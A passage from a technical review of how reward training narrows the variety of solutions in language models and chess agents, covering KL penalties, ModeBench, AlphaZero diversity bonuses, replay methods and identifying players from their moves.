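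Dymetman argues that the mode-seeking explanation could still be right if the network cannot represent the best policy. The network can then only approximate that policy, and when β is small, the objective gives far more weight to removing the last errors than to keeping the valid outputs in their original proportions. In his example, five possible outputs have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. One candidate policy keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions but makes errors 7% of the time. Another makes errors 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on the third output. The second candidate scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.064.

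The same trade-off could make a chess model avoid queen moves when it can't reliably tell legal ones from illegal ones. No experiment has yet separated the effect Dymetman describes from those of sampling noise and feedback in a real language model, and all three may operate at once.

### Proof checkers

Formal theorem proving is a good place to look for these effects because its reward depends only on rules. A language model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. This is much harder than playing a legal move because the steps must also lead to the theorem, so the model makes many more errors for training to remove.

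He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a proving model with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. They tested it on 200 other theorems and counted how many it proved at least once. The trained model proved clearly more than the original when given up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when given hundreds.

Success over many attempts depends on proofs that a model rarely finds. If a model proves a theorem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts. If training cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 40%, though nobody would notice the difference in a single attempt. A drop in success over many attempts can therefore mean that the model has lost unusual proofs of the same theorem, or that it has become worse at some difficult theorems.

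In a second, more direct analysis of variety, He and colleagues took the first 800 training theorems and ranked the attempts at each by how likely the original model was to write them. They then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. The researchers call this rank bias.

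He and colleagues did not expect the formula that GRPO optimises to favour common proofs over rare ones. Within each batch, GRPO stops rewarding further increases in an answer's probability once that probability has risen by a set factor, such as 1.2. In principle a rare proof should reach that limit as readily as a common one, so they attribute the bias to the optimiser that carries out the updates.

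The choice of algorithm may also matter. GRPO usually makes one update from each batch of answers. When the researchers made two, the common proofs tended to reach their update limit first, which left the second update to work on rarer ones. The number of theorems that the model proved at least once during training rose from 7,860 with ordinary GRPO to 8,008, compared with 7,707 for a model that did not train. The reward was the same, but this version also had a KL penalty five times as strong, so the extra update may not explain the whole gain. The researchers report that a stronger penalty by itself helped prevent losses at large N but brought little improvement.

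### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The usual check in RLVR for mathematics is weaker because it covers only the final answer. Yu and colleagues stress that passing this check does not make the reasoning valid. A model may reach the right answer by guessing or by making two errors that cancel out. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, likewise criticise methods that train step-by-step graders by assuming that a correct final answer implies correct steps.

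Lean accepts any proof in which every step is valid. A final-answer check also accepts flawed arguments that reach the right answer, so some of the variety among the solutions it rewards consists of different mistakes. A model that became more careful would lose that part of its variety, which would be an improvement.

For the same reason, a fall in total entropy is poor evidence that a model has lost its style. In the chess example, the expert's choices have an entropy of 1.69 bits before training. Removing every illegal move while keeping the ratio 5:3:1 lowers this to 1.35 bits with no change in preferences among legal moves. Yu and colleagues write the general relation as

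H(Y) = H(R) + p₊ H(Y | success) + p₋ H(Y | failure),

where Y is the model's full response, R is whether it passes the check, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of passing and failing. Training can reduce the total by making success more certain, by cutting down on failures, or by narrowing the successful responses, and only the last affects variety among rewarded solutions.

Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six versions of RLVR. They used an automatic classifier, which they checked against human judgements, to group the solutions with valid reasoning by mathematical strategy. Wherever they had enough data to judge, the trained model used a somewhat narrower range of valid strategies than the original model, so some of the lost entropy was useful variety. Because they ran each setting only once, the size of the loss in any one setting is uncertain.

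### ModeBench

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the need for such a classifier with ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct solutions. A program checks whether each response is correct and also identifies which solution it is. Differences in wording do not count.

| Task | What the model must do | What makes two solutions different | Known solutions per problem (average) |
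|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Finish colouring a network so that no linked points match | The colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target from given numbers | The calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The intermediate equations | 5.0 |
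| PantryPlan | Choose foods that meet dietary limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The main measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem are different solutions. If q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c, then

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c².

PCMD is 0 if a model always gives the same correct solution and 0.5 if it divides its correct responses evenly between two solutions. In the chess example, PCMD for the legal moves falls from 0.57 at the start to 0.27 once plain gradient ascent has cut illegal moves to 0.1%. PCMD ignores wrong answers, so making fewer errors does not by itself lower it.

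The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each of the five tasks with three versions of RLVR. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest change was in Python, where the original model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way, depending on the version of RLVR. However, PCMD can only be calculated for problems with at least two correct responses, so the averages before and after training may cover different problems.

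They also tested how well a KL penalty protects variety in a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model. On PantryPlan, its PCMD was 0.91 before training, 0.000 after training without the penalty, and 0.93 after training with a penalty of β = 0.3. The penalty therefore preserved variety, as the theory predicts. On MathIR, the same penalty held back learning. The model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, whereas a method that rehearsed its earlier correct solutions solved 82%.

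A larger β preserved more of the original variety across the tasks where that variety could be measured. If training had reached the best policy, β should have made no difference, because the relative probabilities of correct answers under that policy are the same for every positive β. The result suggests that these models stopped well short of that policy, so how training proceeds matters at least as much as which policy the objective favours.

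Large commercial and open models are also narrow. Seven models available by September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, answered 99.1% of the questions on the benchmark's three easier levels correctly, with a mean PCMD of 0.232. The most varied of the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% correctly. Even in 512 responses to each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found only one to four solutions on average, fewer than 2% of those available. The models were not measured before reward training, so these tests cannot show whether RLVR, other training or the original data made them so narrow.

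### Narrower agents can be easier to tell apart

d'Aliberti and colleagues report that each of the seven models varied little in its answers, but that different models collapsed onto different ones. A mixture of responses from two models therefore covered more correct solutions than the responses of either one. The models came from different companies and differed in much more than their reward training, so this result does not show that the reward preserved their differences.

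Narrowing can increase the difference between agents, as it did for the two players whose 80–20 opening preferences became fixed habits. Plain gradient ascent can also have this effect. Suppose we start with the expert from the first example and a second expert that prefers B to A by the same margin, so that its legal moves are in the ratio 3:5:1. We train each this way until illegal moves fall to 0.1%, then apply the entropy decomposition from the start of the report to their legal moves only.

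| Stage | Within agents (bits) | Between agents (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.35 | 0.04 |
| After plain gradient ascent | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | 1.35 | 0.04 |

Each expert becomes more predictable, and a single legal move now gives ten times as much information about which expert played it. The penalty instead preserves the original small difference. So a legality reward that narrows every persona could make the personas easier to recognise, although they would be exaggerated versions of the originals.

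The effect reverses where two experts share a favourite move. If both prefer A, one strongly and the other only slightly, continued training pushes both towards always playing A, and the difference between them in that position eventually disappears. This may be the more common case for the chess experts, since most of their play comes from the general model they all started from. Narrowing would then sharpen a persona in positions where it has its own favourite move and erase it where it only changes the odds of playing a shared favourite. Sampling noise could also make two copies of the same expert diverge, as chance did with AlphaZero's runs in the Ruy Lopez.

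## How can training keep several styles without losing strength?

Separate training runs of AlphaZero developed different openings by chance, but each run required the full amount of computation, and nobody could control how much the runs would differ. Zahavy and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that directly rewards players for differing from one another. It trains ten players with the computation normally used for one, and all ten beat an ordinary AlphaZero trained with the same amount.

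### One network, ten players

All ten players share a single network. Its input is the chess position and the player's number, so the same weights can produce different moves for player 2 and player 5. As in AlphaZero, the network outputs move probabilities and an expected result. A third output estimates how much reward the player will get for being different.

To measure difference, training keeps a record of each player's average board. For every type of piece and every square, the record holds how often the player has that piece there. It also holds how often the player still has the right to castle. Call this list of averages ψ. The distance d between two players is the distance between their lists. Training compares player i with its nearest teammate j and rewards a position with features φ by

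(1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where ℓ is a target distance that the researchers choose.

The product φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ) is large when the position has features that appear more often in player i's games than in its teammate's. For example, suppose player i's king is on g1, its usual square after castling, in 60% of positions, and the teammate's king is there in 40%. The difference for that square is 0.2, so having the king on g1 adds 0.2 to player i's product. A small difference in habits therefore tends to grow.

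The bracket limits this growth. It equals 0.875 when the players are half the target distance apart and zero when they reach the target. At 1.2 times the target it is −0.73, so the bonus becomes a penalty that pushes the players closer together. Zahavy and colleagues explain that simply adding a diversity bonus to the game reward often produces policies that are either strong or diverse, but not both. Here the bonus disappears when the players reach the target distance, so training is free to improve their results.

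For every player except player 0, the reward is a weighted sum of this bonus and the game result. Player 0 is rewarded only for the game result, although it shares the network with the other nine players. Those nine players' searches also count the expected bonus, so it influences their moves in matches as well as in training.

### How differently the ten players played

The players developed recognisable habits. Player 2 tended to castle early on the kingside, while player 3 castled later and occasionally on the queenside. Player 5 often advanced its g-pawn one square and developed a bishop behind it. Most players' rooks spent more time on the seventh rank than on any other except the first, but player 2 often placed one on the third.

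Their openings differed as well. In eight popular positions where humans disagree about the best continuation, the players chose different moves. Grandmasters play all of these moves, though some only rarely. Zahavy and colleagues also counted how many different moves the team chose in each of 3,233 standard openings. With 400 search simulations per move, the number used in training, the average was 2.45. It fell to 1.65 with 100,000 simulations and to 1.26 with only one.

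These differences are modest for a whole team. If each player always chooses its top move, the averages imply a difference between players of at most 1.29 bits with 400 simulations and 0.72 bits with 100,000. The players must have agreed in many openings.

Zahavy and colleagues offer two explanations for the peak at 400 simulations. The first is the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds that players of medium strength can differ the most. The second is that the diversity bonus was fitted to the search length used in training, since the average boards came from games with 400 simulations. Training with longer searches should move the peak if the second explanation is right. If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, strong play itself limits how much variety any bonus can produce.

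### Puzzles and matches

The team was tested on the five puzzle sets mentioned earlier, this time with the largest training setup and 100 million simulations per position. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Puzzle set | Ordinary AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, one player chosen | Team, any player correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
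| Penrose (53) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

The fourth column uses the stricter score described earlier, in which a rule picks one player. The clearest gain is on Hard Talkchess, where the team solved about 23 more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero. The 12-point gain on the Challenge set amounts to fewer than two puzzles. Each system was also trained only once at this size, so some of the differences could be luck.

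The team also had the advantage of more searching, because all ten players searched each position before the rule chose one. To check whether this explained the gain, Zahavy and colleagues let the best player of a smaller team search the same Lichess puzzles repeatedly with different random seeds. A varied team still solved more than the repeated player, whatever the team size or search length. So different players found solutions that one player was likely to keep missing.

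The matches against ordinary AlphaZero, which was trained on results alone, test strength more directly. Each game started from one of 74 openings that grandmaster Matthew Sadler picked because they strongly favour one side, which makes draws less common. Both programs played both sides of every opening, with 400 simulations per move. Player 0 scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo. The nine players that also earned the diversity bonus led by 21 to 29 Elo, so rewarding them for being different lowered their strength by at most about 8 Elo compared with player 0.

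Zahavy and colleagues think the players improved because their shared network was trained on a wider range of games. This would also explain why player 0 improved even though it earned no bonus itself.

Choosing a player to suit the opening raised the lead by another 20 Elo, to 50. All the players did about equally well in one line of the French defence, for instance, but player 0 was strong in one line of the Benoni and comparatively weak in the Blumenfeld gambit. The researchers repeated the matches with 500 random seeds and chose the player for each repeat using the results of the other 499. The gain therefore depended on results from many other games against the same opponent from the same openings, and a new opponent might require different choices.

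### Varying the opponents

Another way to encourage different styles is to vary whom each player trains against. Zahavy and colleagues compared six schemes, from ordinary self-play to mixtures of teammates based on a Nash equilibrium. No scheme consistently solved more puzzles than the others. They attribute this to chess being largely transitive, which means specialised counter-strategies bring little benefit. They compared the schemes by puzzles solved, so some may still have produced more distinct styles than others.

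Varied opponents have helped more in games where strategies counter one another. In 2019, AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II in a league of current agents, past versions and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others. Zahavy and colleagues credit the league with significantly improving its play. *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-Based Self-Play* (2024) instead varied the agents' attitudes to risk, training some to prepare for bad outcomes and others to pursue good ones. The agents developed different styles of play and remained competitive.

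### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

A validity reward needs a different remedy, since the problem there is the extra reinforcement that common answers receive. Sinha and colleagues cancel this advantage with inverse probability scaling. For each outcome o in a group of samples, they replace its reward r(o) with

r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε),

where p̂(o) is the outcome's share of the group and ε is a small floor that prevents very rare outcomes from earning enormous rewards. GRPO then continues as usual.

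Suppose a chess expert samples eight legal moves for one position: A five times, B twice and C once. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from this group. With scaling and a floor of 0.1, each A gets a reward of 1.6, each B gets 4 and C gets 8. The group average is 3. After GRPO's normalisation, each A gets −0.65, each B +0.47 and C +2.33, so training makes A less likely and C much more likely.

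In the simple one-choice case, Sinha and colleagues show that the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

(rᵢ − rⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ) · Σ r,

where Σ r is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. If two rewards are equal, only the second term remains, and it always reduces the lead of the more common outcome. The changes stop when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones, the model gives every valid answer equally often.

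This scaling produced the large gains in coverage of valid hypotheses described earlier. It also helped a language model design drug-like molecules. On one task, with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, REINVENT, an established method, found 418 different molecules above a demanding quality threshold, while the language model with this scaling found 1,580. On a harder task with half the budget and a slightly lower threshold, REINVENT found 1 and the language model found 1,478.

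The method depends on reliable counts. In one task, groups of four samples recovered 18% of the valid hypotheses and groups of sixteen recovered up to 44%, but larger groups gave erratic results because a rare outcome can receive a very large reward. The method also depends on how an outcome is defined. In the grid experiment with two equally rewarded destinations, the scaling counted destinations rather than routes, so the agent kept visiting both destinations but settled on a few of the routes to each.

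*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to outcomes that never repeat exactly by dividing each reward by the density of similar outcomes. In one test, an agent moved across a square with four equally high peaks of reward. Ordinary GRPO ended at the same peak every time, while the scaled version made 24% to 26% of its visits to each peak. But the scaled version's average reward was 4.59, compared with 6.96 for GRPO, because sampling in proportion to reward meant it also spent time on the slopes, while the GRPO agent stayed close to the top of one peak.

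Inverse scaling would seriously weaken an agent in a competitive game, because it trains the policy to choose moves in proportion to their reward. If one move wins 60% of the time and another 40%, the policy would play them in a ratio of three to two, while a strong player would nearly always choose the better one. Inverse scaling is therefore best suited to tasks in which every rewarded answer is equally good.

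A legality reward in chess doesn't meet that condition either, because it rewards all legal moves equally even though some are stronger than others. The two experts from the previous section had preferences of 5:3:1 and 3:5:1 among three legal moves, and full inverse scaling would bring both to 1:1:1. Each expert would become less predictable, but nobody could tell them apart, and an expert that chose evenly among all its legal moves would play terribly. Its strength and persona both came from imitation, and both depend on some legal moves being more likely than others.

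### Rehearsing one example of each solution

Inverse scaling can only reward an answer that appears in the current group, so it can't restore one that the model has almost stopped producing. d'Aliberti and colleagues address this with mode replay, which stores solutions and rehearses them.

Each training problem has its own store, which is empty at first. The model writes 16 responses to a problem, and the verifier checks which are correct and which solution each one represents. Whenever a new solution appears, the program saves one example of it, up to 16 per problem. After that, finding the same solution again changes nothing in the store. Each training step combines ordinary reward training on the new responses with rehearsal of one problem's store, and the program takes the stores in turn. The rehearsal minimises

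−(1/k) Σ log π(e) / |e|,

where k is the number of stored examples, π(e) is the model's probability of writing example e, and |e| is its length in tokens. All stored solutions have equal weight, so the program rehearses one that the model found once as often as one it found a thousand times.

The researchers added replay to two forms of reward training, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Dr. GRPO resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. MaxRL gives correct responses more weight when they are rare, and the version with replay is called Re:Max. The table shows how replay changed accuracy and PCMD, the measure of variety among correct responses, on the ModeBench tasks.

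| Model size (parameters) | Replay added to | Problems solved within 8 attempts | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | +33.7 points | +0.294 |
| 0.5 billion | MaxRL | +30.7 points | +0.300 |
| 1 billion | Dr. GRPO | +44.2 points | +0.271 |
| 1 billion | MaxRL | +13.3 points | +0.049 |
| 3 billion | Dr. GRPO | +27.9 points | +0.134 |
| 3 billion | MaxRL | +15.4 points | +0.088 |

Replay raised accuracy as well as variety, partly because it let the models learn from more training steps. On the Python task, only 1.5% of the smallest model's groups under Dr. GRPO contained both correct and wrong responses. The model could learn nothing from the other groups through ordinary training, but replay continued to train it in those steps.

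To test whether equal weighting mattered, d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried rehearsing solutions in proportion to how often the model found them. Equal weighting produced about 0.32 more distinct correct solutions per eight responses in the smallest model, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Remembering successes is therefore only part of the benefit, because proportional rehearsal reinforces the solution the model already finds most often.

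There is less evidence for larger models, because the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only once on each of four tasks. Replay increased accuracy on three of them and made little difference on the fourth, meal planning. On the equation-solving task, training without replay eventually failed completely, while the model trained with replay solved 74% of problems within eight attempts. But that model's PCMD was only 0.017, so replay preserved its ability to solve the problems but almost none of its variety.

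Replay needs a verifier that can distinguish between solutions. If the verifier checks only the final answer to a mathematical problem, as is usual, the replay store holds only one example per problem. In chess, the move itself would serve as the label, but rehearsing legal moves equally would, like inverse scaling, push an expert towards treating its grandmaster's favourite move and a pointless pawn move alike.

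### Keeping a style that already exists

These methods can all produce variety, but none protects a particular style. The diversity bonus pushes AlphaZero's players apart in whatever way they happen to differ, and equal rehearsal pushes a model towards using its solutions equally often. To keep an existing style, training needs a record of that style and a penalty for departing from it. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model provides both.

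d'Aliberti and colleagues compared the two approaches on the smallest model. In meal planning, the strong KL penalty that preserved the original model's variety also gave slightly higher accuracy than Dr. GRPO with replay, solving 82.5% of problems within eight attempts against 79.7%. With replay, PCMD was also much lower, at 0.56. The penalty did worse in graph colouring, where replay gave a better combination of accuracy and variety at every strength of penalty tested. A penalty can preserve only the variety in the reference model, whereas replay can add any solution that the model finds during training.

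Li and colleagues made a more selective anchor, which acts only when training suppresses something the original model could do. Before training, they sampled 128 responses per mathematics problem from the original model and kept up to three different correct ones. During training, if a stored solution's average log-probability per token is lower by b under the current model than under the original, the model rehearses that solution with weight 1 − exp(−b). Otherwise, the weight is zero.

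They counted a solution as forgotten if its probability had dropped at least tenfold. With this method, the models forgot 0% to 4% of the original correct solutions tested, including solutions to problems they had not trained on. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also solved 41.2% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 37.9% after ordinary GRPO. When the researchers instead rehearsed every stored solution at full weight, the model stayed close to the original and solved only 38.5%. Rehearsing everything at full weight can thus preserve behaviour by preventing learning, and the selective version avoided much of this problem.

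The same principle can, in theory, preserve a chess persona when training rewards winning. Suppose Expert 1 chooses between moves A and B in the ratio 5:3, and Expert 2 in the ratio 3:5. Each trains on game results with a KL penalty, with weight β = 0.1, for departing from its own starting policy. If A's expected score is higher by g points per game, the best policy for each expert multiplies its starting odds of choosing A over B by exp(g/β).

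| A's advantage in expected score | Expert 1 chooses A | Expert 2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 42% |
| 0.30 | 97% | 92% |

Without the penalty, the best policy for both experts would be to always play A if it had any advantage. With the penalty, they still disagree when the moves are nearly equal and mostly agree when B is a serious mistake. Training therefore removes most of the errors but keeps most of the persona where a choice is a matter of style. A smaller β would make the experts stronger and more alike. The calculation assumes that a move is worth the same to both experts and that training reaches the best policy, which it may not.

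Experiments support part of this. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) anchored search in chess and Go to a network trained on human games. The combination played better than the network alone and predicted human moves more accurately. Strength and human-like play can therefore improve together, at least when the starting network makes mistakes that the humans it imitates would avoid. But the anchor represented human players in general, and the gain came from searching before each move, with no further reward training.

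*Matilda* (2026) comes closer to individual style. It guides search with a network that predicts human moves, and it adds a description of a particular player's style that is designed to be separate from the player's rating. It is intended for play above 2500 Elo, roughly grandmaster level. It too adds strength through search, and it leaves open whether a style would survive thousands of updates that reward winning.

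No published method appears to have been shown to preserve a named individual's style through training on game results. Frisoni and colleagues left reward training out of their main style experiments so that it would not confuse the results. Their persona experts would suit a test of whether style survives reward training. Each expert would be anchored to its own copy from before that training, and the test would need to check whether it still predicted its own grandmaster's moves better than the other experts did.

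## Can one tell which agent made a move?

One can rarely identify a player from a single move, but often can from a hundred games. A test of the persona experts would have to check which candidate best predicts a set of moves. This is a form of behavioural stylometry, which means identifying who acted from the actions alone. The number of moves needed depends mainly on how much the candidates' preferences differ.

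### How much one choice reveals

Suppose two agents keep reaching positions with two reasonable moves, A and B. Agent 1 plays A with probability 0.6, and Agent 2 plays it with probability 0.4. An observer who starts with even odds multiplies the odds on Agent 1 by 1.5 after each A and divides them by 1.5 after each B. On a logarithmic scale, each A adds 0.405 nats of evidence and each B takes away the same amount. If Agent 1 is playing, the average gain per choice is

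0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 nats,

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Agent 1's policy from Agent 2's. Odds of 99 to 1 require ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, so reaching them takes about 57 choices.

| Agent 1 plays A | Agent 2 plays A | Evidence per choice (nats) | Choices needed for 99-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 0.0032 | about 1,400 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.081 | about 57 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.83 | about 6 |
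| 100% | 0% | unlimited | 1 |

The evidence from each choice grows roughly with the square of the gap between the agents, so a gap one fifth as large requires about 25 times as many choices. These numbers are averages. After 57 choices in the second row, the odds would have reached 99 to 1 slightly less than half the time, and they would favour the wrong agent about 6% of the time. Naming the right agent 99% of the time takes about 130 choices if the number is fixed in advance.

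Positions where both agents have the same preferences add no evidence, so if the agents differ in only one position in ten, the observer needs ten times as many moves as if they differed in every position. Adding candidates matters less. With 2,844 equally likely candidates, reaching 99-to-1 odds on the right one takes about 12.6 nats of evidence, less than three times as much as with two. This assumes that all the other candidates are equally easy to rule out, but in practice the most similar one causes most of the difficulty.

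Separate AlphaZero training runs can be very easy to tell apart in some positions. In the Ruy Lopez, a single 3...a6 sampled from the network makes it about 45 times as likely that the network came from the first run as from the second, and two such samples make it about 2,000 times as likely.

### Identifying people from their games

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise online chess players. The network takes the board before and after each of a player's moves and summarises the game as a list of 512 numbers. Training makes the lists for one player's games more similar to each other and less similar to other players' lists. To identify an unknown player, the researchers average the lists from 100 of that player's games and choose the candidate whose own average, from another 100 games, is most similar.

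They compared this network with a much simpler method that only records the first five moves available from each game.

| Players | Candidates | Moves available | Network correct | Simple method correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 2,844 | Whole game | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Amateurs | 2,844 | First 15 removed | 85.4% | 26.8% |
| High-ranked | 2,157 | Whole game | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| High-ranked | 2,157 | First 15 removed | 30.8% | 3.9% |

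The 98% result therefore depends a lot on openings that players repeat from memory. Among high-ranked players, a simple record of opening moves identifies the player more accurately than the network does. But the network still identifies most amateurs without the opening, and differences in strength do not explain its success. Among 522 players rated between 1900 and 2000, it picked the right one 92.5% of the time with the first 15 moves removed.

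Removing the first 15 moves does not remove the opening's influence, because the opening shapes the positions that follow. Even when the researchers built players' averages only from later moves, players with the same favourite first move tended to group together. The researchers also split each player's games as White into those that began with 1. e4 and those that began with 1. d4. On average, the two sets were as far apart as the games of different players. The network may therefore be partly recognising the kind of position a player likes to reach. This also suggests that someone with two accounts could make them harder to link by playing different openings on each, which is relevant to the researchers' warning that stylometry threatens anonymity.

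Accuracy may have fallen to 31% for high-ranked players because strong players converge on the same moves. The drop could also have come from differences in the data, since the network had trained only on amateurs, and many of the stronger players' games came from another website or were played at faster time limits. A network trained on high-ranked players did even worse, but it had far fewer players to learn from. Even 31% is hundreds of times better than guessing at random among 2,157 people.

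Human experts also find elite players hard to classify. In the survey by Frisoni and colleagues, 80% of respondents agreed that one can recognise professionals by their moves. But when asked to assign a dominant style to each of the ten grandmasters behind the persona experts, the respondents agreed strongly on only four.

### Mistakes as evidence

A second method resembles the persona experts more closely. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started with Maia, a network that predicts human moves, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 amateur players. To identify a player, they ran all 400 copies on 100 games and chose the copy that predicted the most moves correctly. This copy belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time, even though a copy is typically only 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate on its own player than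 on others.

They also derived a number of moves that is enough to identify a player reliably. Suppose each copy predicts other players' moves with probability p, which is at least one half, and its own player's with probability p(1 + ε). If successes are independent from move to move, the right copy among n has the most correct predictions with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of moves exceeds

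(24/ε²) · (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

The formula gives about 19,900 moves for 400 players, success rates of 50% and 55%, and a 90% chance of picking the right copy. (The paper's worked example uses ln 100 where this target requires ln 10.) The formula is cautious, since 100 games contain only a few thousand moves by one player. But its ε² term gives the same square law as the two-agent example.

The researchers repeated the test using only blunders, which they defined as moves that reduced the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy was 98.9%, compared with 98.3% for all moves. They conclude that mistakes are the most revealing moves, but the difference amounts to only two or three players out of 400, which is weak evidence. The stronger result is that blunders alone were enough to identify players, even though they made up only about 35% of the moves.

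The kinds of mistakes players make identify them better than the sizes of those mistakes. When the researchers tried to identify players from the sizes of their errors alone, they succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. For example, two amateurs may lose equally often through oversights, one by missing knight forks and the other by misjudging endgames.

Training that removes errors therefore removes some of the evidence of which agent made a move. The two experts from the previous section choose move A over move B 62.5% and 37.5% of the time, so telling them apart before training takes about 36 choices. If B is a serious mistake that lowers the score by 0.3 points per game, the best policies under an outcome reward with a KL penalty choose A 97% and 92% of the time, respectively, and telling them apart would take about 220 choices. If the two moves are equally good, about 36 choices are still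 enough after training.

A legality reward does not penalise these human mistakes, because a blunder is usually a legal move. Training with it could even make agents easier to identify. In the earlier example, where plain gradient ascent sharpened two experts' opposite preferences, telling the experts apart would take about 40 choices before training and about four afterwards.

Reinforcement learning can also reward human-like mistakes directly. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, trained a language model connected to a chess engine on six tasks, including predicting human moves. They report that under time pressure the model makes the same blunders as people. How much errors reveal about which agent made a move therefore depends on what behavior is rewarded.

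### Do the persona experts resemble their grandmasters?

Frisoni and colleagues tested their experts' styles after imitation training and before any training with rewards. In one test, they measured how much probability each expert gave to the moves in games it had not seen. Every expert gave higher probability to its own grandmaster's moves than, on average, to those of the other nine players, and nine of the ten experts gave their own grandmaster's moves the highest probability of all. The advantage was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame, so memorised openings cannot explain all of it.

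Some grandmasters are easier to predict than others, which weakens this comparison. Even the general chess model predicted Firouzja's moves more often than Anand's. An expert may therefore do well on its own grandmaster's games partly because that player is predictable. Comparing different experts on the same games is more informative.

| Grandmaster | Own expert predicts the move | Other experts, on average | Difference (points) |
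|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | 45.2% | 43.7% | +1.5 |
| Aronian | 48.2% | 45.7% | +2.5 |
| Carlsen | 49.3% | 48.1% | +1.3 |
| Caruana | 49.1% | 47.3% | +1.8 |
| Firouzja | 49.0% | 48.6% | +0.3 |
| Giri | 49.3% | 45.4% | +3.9 |
| Nakamura | 48.8% | 48.0% | +0.8 |
| Nepomniachtchi | 47.7% | 45.8% | +1.9 |
| So | 49.9% | 47.2% | +2.6 |
| Vachier-Lagrave | 46.5% | 46.6% | −0.1 |

The paper's text describes the advantage as consistent, but the Vachier-Lagrave expert, which had the fewest training games, has none. The average advantage is 1.7 points, compared with 4 to 5 for the amateurs' personalised networks. By the square law, telling grandmasters apart this way would take roughly seven times as many moves as for the amateurs.

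In another test, the researchers trained an image-based network to recognise the ten grandmasters from pictures of the board as a game progressed. The network ranked the ten players by how closely their style matched the game. On real games, the right player was among the top five 80% of the time (50% by chance) and among the top three 68% of the time (30% by chance). On games that the experts played against Stockfish, the expert's grandmaster was among the top five 72% of the time. If all ten experts played identically, this figure would average 50%, so their games differ in ways that correspond to their grandmasters.

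A top-five result is still weak evidence about any particular player. If all ten are equally likely initially, learning that Carlsen is in the top five raises his probability from 10% to about 16%. Frisoni and colleagues conclude that such methods do not reliably distinguish the players, and they left this test out of their main analysis. The test would also be an insensitive measure of the effect of legality training, because an expert could change considerably and still have its grandmaster in the top five.

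### Do routing weights show who chose a move?

Mixture of Masters combines the five strongest experts into one larger model. In many of its layers, a small component called a router assigns each expert a weight based on the game so far. The two experts with the highest weights process the input, and the model adds their outputs in proportion to those weights. One aim of this design is to let analysts trace a decision to recognisable chess personas.

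The router learned to clearly favour some experts over others, without instructions on which grandmaster to use in which position. To test whether this came from the personas, Frisoni and colleagues built three control models with the same design but trained their experts on random selections of the grandmasters' games instead of on one player each.

| Measure | Mixture of Masters | Random controls |
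|---|---|---|
| Top two experts have at least 50% of the weight | 99.9% of cases | 18% to 21% |
| Top two experts have at least 60% of the weight | 84.0% of cases | 0% to 0.6% |
| Average gap between second and third experts | 7.8 points | 2.1 points |

If the router treated all five experts equally, the top two would have 40% of the weight. The comparison shows that grouping games by player makes the experts differ in ways the router can use. The full model also played better than the controls. But players' games differ in openings, periods and opponents as well as in style. A control that grouped games by opening, for example, would help show which of these differences matters.

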